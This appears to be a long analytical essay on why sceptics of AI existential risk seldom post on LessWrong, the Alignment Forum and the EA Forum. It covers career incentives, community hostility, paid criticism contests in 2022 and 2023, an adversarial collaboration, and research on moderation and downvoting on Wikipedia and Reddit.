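Ahmed and colleagues did not study the AI ethics community in depth, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that nobody has produced an equivalent analysis of it. The lack of a comparison makes the safety community look more closed, though ethics researchers might be just as reluctant to admit outsiders.

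A LessWrong member posted the abstract and introduction of the study by Ahmed and colleagues to the site, and the post drew three comments. One reader found the text hard to read and couldn't find its main point. The member replied that they had only wanted to share the link, and the third comment was about formatting abstracts. Nobody discussed the study's claim that the forum's members were turning shared moral convictions into claims to knowledge. One post with three comments is weak evidence, but it is an example of a critic being tolerated and ignored.

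### Career rewards

Academics advance through peer-reviewed papers, and a forum post doesn't count as one. The clearest testimony about this comes from safety researchers outside universities, explaining why they don't write papers. In 2023 David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, reported on LessWrong what they usually told him. According to Transformer, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. An academic could give much the same reasons for not writing forum posts.

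Krueger also suggested, in what he called a cynical explanation, that researchers who don't publish protect themselves from competition, because anyone interested in their subject has to come to them. Another user disagreed, saying that someone who writes only on LessWrong will get fewer citations and less recognition, and may see others take their ideas. That user thought safety researchers had simply decided that formatting papers for academia wasn't worth the effort.

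The career explanation can't be complete, because machine learning academics do spend time on informal writing. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big conference papers on Twitter before the conference. A tweet earns no more credit with a hiring committee than a LessWrong post does. Academics probably choose Twitter because their colleagues, reviewers and future students are there, and relatively few of them read LessWrong.

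### The forums' reputation

Krueger wrote that LessWrong had endorsed arguments that were wrong because they depended on unstated assumptions, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents". He said this can make the site's users look like overconfident amateurs to machine learning researchers, who see them as being at the peak of "mount stupid", the point at which beginners who have learned a little feel most confident.

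Krueger is sympathetic to AI safety, and in *AI x-risk reduction* he explained why he chose to work on it in academia rather than industry. He thought that many of LessWrong's arguments pointed at important intuitions, and that researchers could fix those arguments with proper definitions and technical work. One user replied that informal sketching was a reasonable way to begin, as long as everyone knew it was a sketch, and that the site should improve its thinking before worrying about looking foolish. This is a fair defence of LessWrong as a place to work out ideas, but it doesn't help with a visiting professor who reads the sketch as a finished argument.

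Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared the suspicion that alignment researchers used to face to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". According to the publication Transformer, researchers in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety community ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods.

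AI safety has since become a respectable subject. Saphra called safety research a very hot topic in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. If the topic's reputation were the main barrier, more academics, including sceptics, should now be appearing on the forums, but nobody has counted them. The testimony about reputation comes from a handful of people who know the safety community unusually well, so they may not speak for researchers who have never looked at it.

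### Political distance and hostility

Thinking that the forums reason poorly is different from objecting morally to their aims. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Some researchers who study AI's present harms objected that the letter drew attention away from what the industry was already doing and toward speculative dangers.

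*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) starts from this dispute and describes how each camp caricatures the other. In these caricatures, ethics researchers care only about social harms such as bias, blame society for them and dismiss recent progress as hype, while alignment researchers care only about extinction, see it as a technical problem and take their philosophy from effective altruism.

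Some ethics researchers describe alignment researchers as a wealthy, uniform group that ignores harm to minorities, and some trace the whole agenda to eugenics. Alignment researchers reply that their critics use words like "fearmongering" in place of arguments. The terminology also causes offence. Bristow and colleagues point out that calling bias a "near-term" issue can make those who work on it sound short-sighted, and that reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that discriminatory policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

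Bristow and colleagues find real disagreements between alignment and ethics researchers behind the caricatures. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build uncontrollable AI agents, while ethics researchers consider the chance of this negligible in the foreseeable future. Alignment research mostly reflects utilitarian values and gives weight to future generations, whereas ethics research prioritizes people who are already disadvantaged. But both camps think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both want strong regulation. Bristow and colleagues add that in many cases the two communities have not substantively interacted.

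This kind of disagreement fits badly into LessWrong's format. The site's moderators want critics to refute particular claims, such as those in Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe. The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is a criticism of the forums' priorities and doesn't refute any item on the list. People who hold this view may also feel that joining the debate would lend it legitimacy.

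Some ethics researchers also distrust mainstream computer science. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast introduction, the editors of the journal issue on AI and power argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in the field's publications. If critics feel excluded from the conferences too, their absence from LessWrong needs no explanation specific to that forum.

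On the EA Forum, one user was pessimistic about cooperation and said they had only seen hostility from ethics researchers toward safety researchers, though they were sure their sample was biased. Another answered that the safety community had long had more influence over AI companies, and that its critics were reacting to harms from the models those companies built. A third had seen no evidence that most people at FAccT, the ethics conference, were hostile, and thought the others were paying too much attention to a few loud people on Twitter.

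In one LessWrong discussion, a user noticed a distaste on the site for research on bias and discrimination. Another replied that the public already worried about such issues roughly as much as it should, and that the topic leads into polarised politics. A third thought the site had been sarcastically dismissive of it until researchers found models that were biased against white people. An ethics researcher who read that discussion might well decide not to join, although no moderator had done anything.

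Hostility explains the absence of some prominent critics who consider the whole movement harmful, but it can't explain the absence of the many researchers in surveys like Field's who simply think the risks are exaggerated and have never said so in public.

### The motivation gap

titotal argues that those sceptics are quieter because they have less motivation to speak, even without moderators or insults to deter them. People who believe that AI might kill everyone have an overwhelming reason to spread the word, prepare rebuttals and make it their job, while people who think the danger is negligible will usually worry about something else.

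titotal illustrates this with an imagined man called Dave, who has never thought about religion. Two polite missionaries come to his door with good brochures and well-prepared arguments. Dave waits for the atheists to call with the other side of the story, but no atheist cares enough to go from door to door. When he looks online, he finds a forum full of crude jokes, and concludes that God probably exists. titotal, who is an atheist, blames Dave's mistake on treating the effort each side made as evidence of who was right.

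If the argument holds for AI, the few sceptics who do write will often have some other motive, such as moral anger, party politics, money, dislike of particular people or the fun of mocking them. Their criticism will therefore tend to be hostile or careless, and forum members will form a low opinion of critics. titotal also complained that a hostile magazine article about effective altruism had prompted mass discussion on the forum, while a careful academic paper against the idea of rapidly self-improving AI received modest upvotes and a few comments. Anyone who noticed this would learn that hostile criticism gets more attention than polite criticism.

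Funding is also lopsided. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. By contrast, titotal had earned nothing from numerous sceptical articles and could not think of any organisation devoted to scepticism about AI risk. A professor's salary might let them write whatever they like, but writing about AI risk would still take time away from their own subject.

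One reader objected that people do high-quality work out of a commitment to finding the truth, and that early advocates of the AI risk argument worked on it even though it hurt their income and reputation. Another answered that motivation is necessary but not sufficient. Paying a hostile critic would not make them rigorous, but a rigorous sceptic won't write a long critique without some reason to do it. The first reader also objected that people love to criticise, particularly when someone else seems to claim moral superiority, so those who disbelieve the argument don't always ignore it. This objection seems stronger.

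titotal discusses a further difficulty, which is that climate change deniers are organised and well funded although they are wrong. They have a motive because climate policy threatens the profits of fossil fuel companies and raises some people's bills. titotal expected similar money to reach AI sceptics once regulation began to threaten technology companies. The Mechanize essay partly fits this pattern, since its authors have a company to defend. If titotal is right, sceptics will write more as the safety movement gains power, and many of them will have a financial interest in the outcome.

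If this argument is right, a shortage of good rebuttals on the forums is only weak evidence that the case for AI risk is sound, because there would be a shortage even if that case were badly wrong. It is also only weak evidence that moderators are driving critics away, because the shortage would exist on a forum with no moderators.

### How much the rules could still matter

The forums' rules may still matter, even though most critics drop out long before they encounter them. The invented figures below, for 1,000 researchers who doubt the AI risk argument, show why. The first share is similar to the 30% of academics in Field's survey who knew at least a little about instrumental convergence, and the others are guesses.

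| Stage | Share who continue | Researchers left |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt the argument | – | 1,000 |
| Know it well enough to criticise it | 30% | 300 |
| Care enough to write a rebuttal | 10% | 30 |
| Choose a forum over a journal, a blog or social media | 20% | 6 |
| Get past a moderator's review | 50% | 3 |

Moderators turned away only three of the 997 missing critics, or 0.3%, but their review, the last step in the process, halved the number of critics on the forum from six to three. One side of the dispute can therefore be right about why most critics are absent while the other is right about why so few of those who try to join get in.

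The stages also affect one another. If researchers hear that LessWrong refuses critics, fewer will choose it, and the fourth row will shrink because of the fifth. If moderators admitted more careless criticism, regulars might become more impatient with critics in general. A survey asking people why they stayed away may miss the first effect, since someone who says "it isn't worth my time" could mean they expect to be refused.

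None of the studies can separate these effects. Field's survey and Gates's interviews include people whether or not they had heard of the forums. Co-authorship records and abstracts would look the same whether LessWrong refused every critic or none. Ahmed and colleagues describe one community without comparing it to another with different rules.

Adding questions about the forums to Field's survey would not help much. If 2% of researchers had ever submitted something to a forum, about two of the 111 respondents would have done so. To hear from 50 such people at the same response rate, a researcher would have to email 25,000 people.

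A cheaper study would compare LessWrong with the EA Forum. LessWrong tightened its review of new users in 2023, while the EA Forum went on admitting almost anyone who was not a spammer. Researchers could match the names of new users to conference records and count how many published AI researchers first posted on each site before and after the change. If LessWrong's share of these first posts fell sharply, the stricter review would be a likely cause. However, many newcomers use pseudonyms, and the change came a few months after the release of ChatGPT, which changed who was interested in both sites.

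An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could invite published sceptics to write a critique for LessWrong and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would face the usual review, the second would be guaranteed publication, and the third would be guaranteed publication and paid a fee. Comparing the first two groups would measure how much the prospect of refusal deters critics, and comparing the last two would measure how much of their silence is due to lack of motive. If 2% accepted under the usual review and 4% with the guarantee, the experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

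## Paid contests for criticism

In 2022 and 2023, people in effective altruism announced three large contests that offered to pay for criticism of their own views. Prize money is an obvious remedy for the lack of motive that titotal described. It also partly addresses the fear Cremer and Kemp had reported that critics would lose funding, at least for critics who accept the hosts' terms.

### The 2022 criticism contest

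Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) launched the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest. Red teaming means looking for the strongest reasonable case against something, regardless of one's own view of it. They had $100,000 from the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm, and organisational help from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The contest offered $20,000 for each of the best entries, $5,000 for each runner-up and $1,000 for each honourable mention. The organisers also offered a separate $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course, but did not award it.

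Entrants did not need any connection to effective altruism and could stay anonymous. They could submit their entry through a form instead of posting it on the EA Forum, so a critic could win without other users voting on the entry. The organisers said they hoped to hear from experts outside the movement.

Judges were to ask how far each entry had changed their minds about something important. They also looked for qualities such as novelty, a focus on specific claims and, where possible, a recommendation someone could act on. Like LessWrong's moderators, the organisers wanted critics to check for existing responses to their argument. An entry could win without meeting every criterion.

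Ten of the 13 original judges worked for or sat on the boards of organisations in or close to the movement, according to the affiliations they gave. No judge could veto a winner, and judges with a conflict of interest were expected to step aside.

The panel received 341 entries, 105 of them through the form. It disqualified about 45, mostly because they were too old, and cast nearly 800 votes, a little over two per entry. It awarded $120,000 to 31 entries.

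### Who won, and for criticising what

The table sorts the 31 winning entries by their main target.

| Target | Winning entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts and strategy | 2 | Jennifer Lin on a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive |
| Other ideas, methods and causes | 12 | Lukas Gloor on the ethics of creating new people |
| Particular organisations | 8 | Alex Bates on the charity evaluator GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model |
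| The movement's culture and habits | 9 | Michael Nielsen's "Notes on effective altruism" |

None of the 31 disputes the AI risk argument as a whole. Lin came closest and won $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. To estimate when AI might transform the economy, Cotra compared the computing power available for training with biological quantities, including the computation evolution used to produce human brains. The evolutionary figure is meant as an upper limit on the computation needed, because a search as large as evolution's ought to find something intelligent too.

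Lin objected that nobody knows how to specify a set of AI designs that is easy enough to search and includes one capable of reaching human level. Without such a set, the ceiling might not hold. She also gave reasons why the designs of 2022 might not scale up to human-level AI. The judges thought these objections addressed the core of the report, but regretted that she gave little help to people who have to act on some estimate anyway. One judge wrote afterwards that they had become less convinced by the evolutionary estimate.

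Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for an essay on Leo Szilárd and Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear weapons and strategy believing that their country was in a race. Belfield feared that well-meaning people in AI would make the same mistake. He accepted that the risk from AI is real but criticised a conclusion that people draw from the argument for it. James Fodor, whose scores on the EA Forum rose over the years, criticised stories about how AI might take over. One judge listed his piece among their favourites, but it did not win a prize.

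The authors are harder to classify than the targets, partly because at least three used anonymous accounts. Several were forum regulars, such as Nuño Sempere, who won two prizes. But outsiders won too. Nielsen is a physicist, and Richard Pettigrew, who received an honourable mention, is an academic philosopher. Bates, who described himself as a relative outsider, won the most money, $25,000 for two entries. Before writing, he asked on the EA Forum which cost-effectiveness models the movement considered its best, to avoid attacking a straw man.

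Bates's win shows that an outsider could succeed by doing careful work on a target the judges respected. But rebuilding a charity's spreadsheet is very different from denying that AI endangers humanity, because spreadsheet errors are easier to check and the organisation can correct them without giving up its purpose. After another winning entry, GiveWell agreed that its estimate for deworming programmes should allow more for benefits that fade over time. It said an earlier correction would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants.

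### Objections to the contest's terms

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes often about AI, entered a criticism of the contest itself. He welcomed the decision to pay for public criticism, but thought the organisers wanted people to question the movement's tactics and perhaps its strategy, not its basic assumptions. He listed 21 of these assumptions, including utilitarianism, an emphasis on what people can measure, and distributing money through grant applications. He strongly disagreed with 13.

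Mowshowitz based his argument on a close reading of the rules. He saw no reason for the judges to look for other virtues if the aim was to change their minds. The preference for constructive suggestions reminded him of workplaces where nobody may mention a problem without offering a solution. He also noted that the organisers defined important issues as those affecting the movement's ability to do good, though a critic might think people could do more good outside it. Mowshowitz conceded that the rules, taken literally, did not forbid deeper criticism. The panel gave him $1,000, although many judges rejected his claims and all had a conflict of interest.

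The list of winners is better evidence than the tone of the rules. An EA Forum user later counted only four winning entries that a sceptical outsider might have written, or that might make a member think less of the movement. This count seems too strict. Pettigrew, for example, attacked the theory of rational choice behind much of the movement's concern for the far future, as a sceptical outsider might well do. But even a generous count would include no attack on the case for AI risk.

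One judge, who described their views as left-wing and non-consequentialist, largely agreed with Mowshowitz and said that important classes of critique were missing, particularly well-informed ones from socialists and anarchists. The judge liked Nielsen's suggestion of a second panel made up of people strongly opposed to effective altruism. They also noted that the most vocal online critics had not taken part, and guessed that people who want the movement to disappear see no reason to improve it. Still, the results made the judge more optimistic about the format.

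The organisers wanted to find errors, test important ideas, raise the average quality of criticism and support a culture of openness, which were more modest aims than some critics assumed. The contest met these aims fairly well. The organisers had also hoped to attract outside experts, with mixed results. They ruled out vetoes because awarding prizes only to entries that satisfied everyone would favour uncontroversial work.

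In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who read 170 entries wrote that almost all the academic papers attacked a version of effective altruism that was years out of date, and that some criticised only a 2009 work by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most entrants made the same points, some of which dated from 2011. The judge thought the repetition could mean that the movement ignores its critics, that critics don't read, or that there are only a few basic objections to make.

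The same judge argued that a fundamental challenge rarely changes anyone's mind at the time. Instead, it makes readers notice certain problems slightly more often, and after about three years they think differently without remembering why. This is plausible, but it also excuses judges from ever reporting a change of mind. The judge admitted that the panel's own weakness was part of the reason the winners might not look fundamental.

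The terms may have discouraged some critics from entering. One person commented under the results that they had wanted to write a fundamental critique but found the task overwhelming and, citing Mowshowitz, were not sure it would be welcome.

One entrant in the contest argued that effective altruism had an unacknowledged conflict of interest because it depended on very rich donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The essay did not win, but a judge included it, with some hesitation, in a list of other entries worth reading. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, soon after the panel announced the winners. The collapse exposed a weakness the entrant had identified, though the entrant had not predicted the collapse itself. A judge later wrote that members of the movement had spotted such problems but that it had no good way to act on their warnings.

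### The prize that FTX's collapse ended

In September 2022 the Future Fund had offered far larger sums to anyone who could change its mind about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, assuming somebody develops human-level AI by 2070. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

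Under Bayes' rule, a judge who starts at 15% needs evidence that favours the sceptical side by a factor of about 2.3 to reach 7%, and about 5.7 to reach 3%. Those factors are not enormous, so a sceptic with good new arguments would have had a realistic chance of winning if the judges had been willing to follow them.

Beckstead and colleagues recognised that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject would admit a mistake. They therefore planned a second panel, made up of superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records of predicting events), who could recommend prizes that the Fund had refused. But this panel would have read only a selection of entries with many upvotes or nominations, so it might never have seen an entry that forum users had voted down.

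Beckstead and colleagues also wanted to test the claim that experts could easily explain what is wrong with speculation about AI but can't be bothered to. A prize of $1.5 million would have been a good test, but FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest finished. The Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

### Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest

Open Philanthropy (2022) decided to run its own contest so that people who had already started writing would not have wasted their effort. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) announced $225,000 in six prizes. Entrants had to address either the probability of human-level AI by 2043 or, assuming such AI arrives by 2070, the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by losing control of it. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the assessment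 and clarifying the underlying concepts for 33%.

The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy staff, whose own estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%, so none of them agreed with a critic who put it at one in a thousand. Critics who think such probabilities are meaningless, or that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, would have struggled to enter.

David Thorstad, a philosopher who had received an honourable mention in 2022, asked for a broader panel. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, replied that he too worried about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview, and feared that judges might overlook an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. But he wanted entries to inform Open Philanthropy's thinking, which he thought an outside judge would find harder to represent. Another user agreed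 and argued that an outsider on the panel would only reward arguments that the funder did not find convincing.

Thorstad replied that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds convincing are not necessarily the good ones. He said an ordinary foundation would appoint at most one or two of its own people as judges and fill the rest of the panel with leading researchers. He added that it would allow at least six months for original work and accept papers of normal academic length, whereas Schukraft and Favaloro discouraged anything over 5,000 words.

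Both positions are reasonable because they serve different purposes. A funder deciding whether to change its grants needs to know what persuades its own staff, but outsiders learn little about a critique's quality from whether it persuaded those staff. Open Philanthropy could have served both purposes by asking outside experts to score the finalists separately and publishing both sets of results.

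Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and gave prizes to these six:

| Winner | Prize | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, in the next 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow its alignment |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | By default, the chance that an AI will feign good behaviour to protect hidden goals is under 1% |
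| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable cases can provide starting estimates for catastrophe and AI takeover |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | Training AI to imitate people is probably safe |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | AI risk forecasts should account for uncertainty in their inputs |

These entries address the AI risk argument much more directly than the 2022 winners did. Schukraft acknowledged that the winners were more sceptical than the staff, but he thought this unsurprising because the contest was looking for the best challenges. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's grants, recorded the full $225,000 in *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023). The movement's largest funder therefore paid people to argue that it was too worried. But Pope was already a well-known dissenter within the movement, and the winners included none of the prominent academic sceptics whose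 work members post on the EA Forum.

The prizes may have been too small to attract outside critics. Averaged over all 135 entries, the prize money comes to about $1,670 per entry, or $42 an hour for a critique that takes 40 hours. The same calculation for the 2022 contest gives about $350 per entry, or $9 an hour. Professors could reasonably ignore both contests unless they expected to win much more than the average entrant.

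Open Philanthropy gave a separate award of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was not a contest entry. Domain experts and superforecasters in the tournament had disagreed widely about the main threats to humanity, and Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its worldview on AI. It had not paid for the tournament, though it had since recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

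### How much the judges moved

When a forum reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft said that he would not say the entries together had moved even the judges' views "a ton". He added that other employees might have chosen different winners. Another reader was upset that the awards made the funder look less worried at a critical time. Others wanted to know which arguments had changed an estimate. Open Philanthropy had said only that the judges found some arguments in the winning entries much more compelling than others, so nobody else could tell which ones had persuaded the judges.

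Judges who are closed to persuasion would probably report that a contest's entries barely changed their minds, but so would open-minded judges who read weak entries. Suppose that before the contest three explanations are equally likely: the judges are closed to persuasion, they are open but the entries are weak, or they are open and the entries are strong. Suppose also that the chance of the judges reporting little change is 95%, 90% and 20% respectively. After such a report, Bayes' rule gives the three explanations probabilities of about 46%, 44% and 10%. The report is evidence against the third explanation, but it hardly helps to choose between the other two.

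Another possibility is that the judges had already heard the best arguments and allowed for them. Staff who work on AI risk for a living have probably met most of the common objections. A sound but familiar objection might be why one judge's estimate was 5% rather than 50%, and reading it again would not change that estimate.

### Paying sceptics and believers to talk

An adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on their disagreement, gives both sides more time than a contest does. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that Open Philanthropy funded in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism recommended the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the two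 groups read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The median sceptic initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, these estimates were 0.12% and 20%. The concerned group moved much further in percentage points, but the shifts were proportionally similar, with its odds falling by a quarter and the sceptics' odds rising by a fifth. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their change.

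The institute tested whether the groups still disagreed because people had not engaged or had not understood each other. It found moderate evidence against this, since both groups put in many hours and could summarise the opposing case well. The groups also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030, but one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. The sceptics were less willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps and tended to assume that the world changes slowly.

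This project is the best evidence that people can remain unconvinced after a fair hearing. Nobody had refused or voted down the sceptics, and the funder had paid for the conversation, yet neither side persuaded the other. If people can still disagree after 80 hours of discussion, a forum's failure to accept a critique is weak evidence that its readers are closed-minded. The project is weaker evidence about hostility to strangers, because the participants had agreed in advance to work together.

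It is not unusual for adversarial collaborations to shift beliefs only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* studied scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers, with some saying that both theories had become more precise.

Smaller payments have continued, such as the $500 that the team behind *AI 2027* gave titotal in 2025 for finding mistakes in its timeline model. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal wrote that Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, had checked the draft for factual errors and promised several changes. Lifland, who had himself won an honourable mention in the 2022 contest, agreed to drop one of the model's arguments. He first wrote that the critique did not significantly change the team's overall forecast, then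 added that the resulting corrections might. The other side could concede a specific error in a published model, which is seldom possible with a general objection to the AI risk argument.

A user asked in *Prizes for EA red teaming* whether the prizes would return and called them an effective way to get helpful criticism. There appears to have been no contest in 2025 or 2026 on the scale of those in 2022 and 2023.

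### Whether the winners stayed

If prizes brought outsiders into the debate, some of them should have kept writing. Bates kept writing at least until he won his second prize in 2023, and Thorstad was still arguing on the EA Forum in May of that year. Lin had not yet posted her review when she won, but said she would put it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Three people are too few to show a pattern, and nobody seems to have tracked whether the others kept writing.

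A prize evidently does not keep even insiders on a forum, since other users listed both Sempere and Pope among the writers who had left or cut back.

A fairer test would compare the 2022 winners with the finalists who narrowly missed a prize, since the two groups probably wrote entries of similar quality. There were about 60 finalists, so each group would have roughly 30 people. If half of the unsuccessful finalists were still posting two years later, more than 80% of the winners would also have to be posting for the study to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect. The organisers would also have to share the finalists' names, which they decided not to publish.

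## What studies of other online communities show

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of how LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum treats dissent. But researchers have measured refusals, downvotes, biased moderation and explanations on Wikipedia, Reddit and news sites, which keep far larger records. Their results suggest which way each mechanism probably works on an AI safety forum, though not how strongly.

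### Refusing a newcomer's first contribution

On Wikipedia, other editors can undo a newcomer's change (a "revert"). In *Don't Bite the Newbies*, Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011) analysed 400,000 revisions and found that newcomers contributed less after a revert, but could not rule out that the reverted newcomers were simply worse editors.

Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, dealt with that problem by judging the newcomers before checking who stayed. They drew 100 newcomers at random from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and coders read each person's first editing session without seeing its date. The coders judged 1,708 people to be at least trying to help. A newcomer counted as staying if they edited again between two and six months later.

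These well-meaning newcomers had about 39% lower odds of staying if they were reverted in their first session, and about 55% lower odds if their work was deleted. For someone with a 25.6% chance of staying otherwise, this corresponds to a chance of about 17% after a revert and 13% after a deletion. The margin of error is wide, and the true reduction in odds after a revert could be anywhere from 15% to 57%. Deletion is closer to LessWrong's refusal of a first post because it often removes a whole new article.

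Halfaker and colleagues also blame rejection for part of Wikipedia's decline. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share who stayed fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. But even if every reverted newcomer had left, the extra reverts would directly explain only about 3 of the 14 percentage points lost. Deletions may explain some of the rest, and newcomers were becoming less likely to stay for reasons unrelated to rejection.

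Removal can also teach people the rules. ChangeMyView is a section of Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, used the delay before each removal to separate the effect of removal from that of having written a bad comment. They compared what users wrote just before and just after a removal with what similar users wrote before their own comments were removed.

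In 775 matched cases from other discussions and 1,139 from the same discussion, users broke the rules less often after having a comment removed. The comparison did not show that removal made them swear less, persuade more people or write more. It covers only users who stayed, and those who had lost a comment left at somewhat higher rates than other members.

On an AI safety forum, refusal should make critics less likely to try again, and those who do return should follow the site's rules better. The same should be true of newcomers who accept the AI risk argument, so refusal would shift the balance of opinion only if moderators refused critics more often or critics gave up more easily. Established academics probably would give up more easily, since they can publish elsewhere.

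### Negative votes

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, found that downvotes led people to post more rather than leave. They studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four news sites (CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop). They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, then paired users whose comments had equal predicted shares but very different actual ones. On CNN this gave 35,640 pairs.

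After a poorly rated comment, users posted about 30% more often than before, compared with 20% more often after a well-rated comment and 15% less often after one that got no feedback. Users who got no feedback were the most likely to leave. Users with poorly rated comments wrote worse comments afterwards and downvoted others more. On CNN, their next comments in the same discussion scored 48 percentage points lower than predicted from their text alone, so readers seem to have held the earlier comment against them.

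Two details weaken the comparison with a critic whose post falls to −8. Cheng and colleagues counted a comment as poorly rated if its share of upvotes was in the bottom quarter for the site. That meant 73% or less on CNN and 96% or less on Breitbart, so many "punished" users had received mostly upvotes. The model also measured quality only roughly, since its predictions had a correlation of just 0.22 with the actual votes. Some pairs may have differed in ways that readers noticed but the model didn't capture.

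If the pattern holds on an AI safety forum, a downvoted critic would tend to stay, argue more and get a worse reception each time. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, that behaviour can trigger a rate limit, which the news sites' voting system did not have. The greater danger for a polite critic would be getting no response. Barnett's complaint that people mostly ignored his arguments, and the sceptical interviews that drew hardly any comments, may therefore matter more than the few negative scores. But a professor posting under their own name may find a public score of −8 more humiliating than an anonymous CNN reader would.

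The users who remain may also be the hardest to persuade. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of Reddit's forum about Britain's departure from the EU, followed users through 27 political periods and found that those who stayed were the most resistant to changing their opinions. Votes or moderators may not have caused this, since people with firm views may enjoy arguing for longer.

### Biased moderators

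The study most relevant to the complaint about AI safety forums is about Reddit, where volunteers moderate each subreddit. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, used removed comments from 1.2 million users and estimated people's political leanings from their language and networks. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own. Huang and colleagues then matched users whose comments had been removed with similar users, and found that removal reduced people's later political speech in the same place. In a simulation, the biased removals intensified echo chambers.

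The study covered more than a hundred local subreddits. In Godfrey (2024), *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, Huang stressed that the bias was not limited to one side. Moderators could show it without holding extreme views. According to Dataconomy (2024), a technology news site, the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62 on a scale from 0 (firmly Republican) to 100 (firmly Democratic).

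Commitment to a cause seems to increase moderators' bias against comments they disagree with. Nautilus, a science magazine, describes an experiment in which participants moderated political comments. Those whose identity was most bound up with their cause deleted almost 30% of the comments they disagreed with and about 16% of those they agreed with. LessWrong's team also has a cause, since it openly says it wants powerful AI to turn out well, but its members know the risk of bias and have a professional habit of trying to correct for it, which the participants lacked.

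Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2018) studied a smaller community, Big Issues Debate, a discussion group on the knitting site Ravelry whose members accused its moderators of bias. Their result was milder. After accounting for users' behavior, they found that moderators may have been harder on people with unpopular views, but that the effect was small and users exaggerated it. Of all these communities, Big Issues Debate is probably the most like LessWrong, because it is a niche debate group with a few known moderators.

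*Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which users dislike content from the other side. In this model, moderators who remove only toxic posts, regardless of the posts' politics, can still reduce the number of civil posts, particularly from ideological minorities. The result depends on the model's assumptions and isn't based on data.

Some survey data show a similar pattern. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, asked 58 members of twelve political subreddits whether they would post particular opinions, and collected 439 answers. People were likely to share about half of the opinions they thought most members held, but only 27.9% of those they thought were in the minority. They were less willing to share minority views in subreddits that removed more posts, but the study found no such link for majority views.

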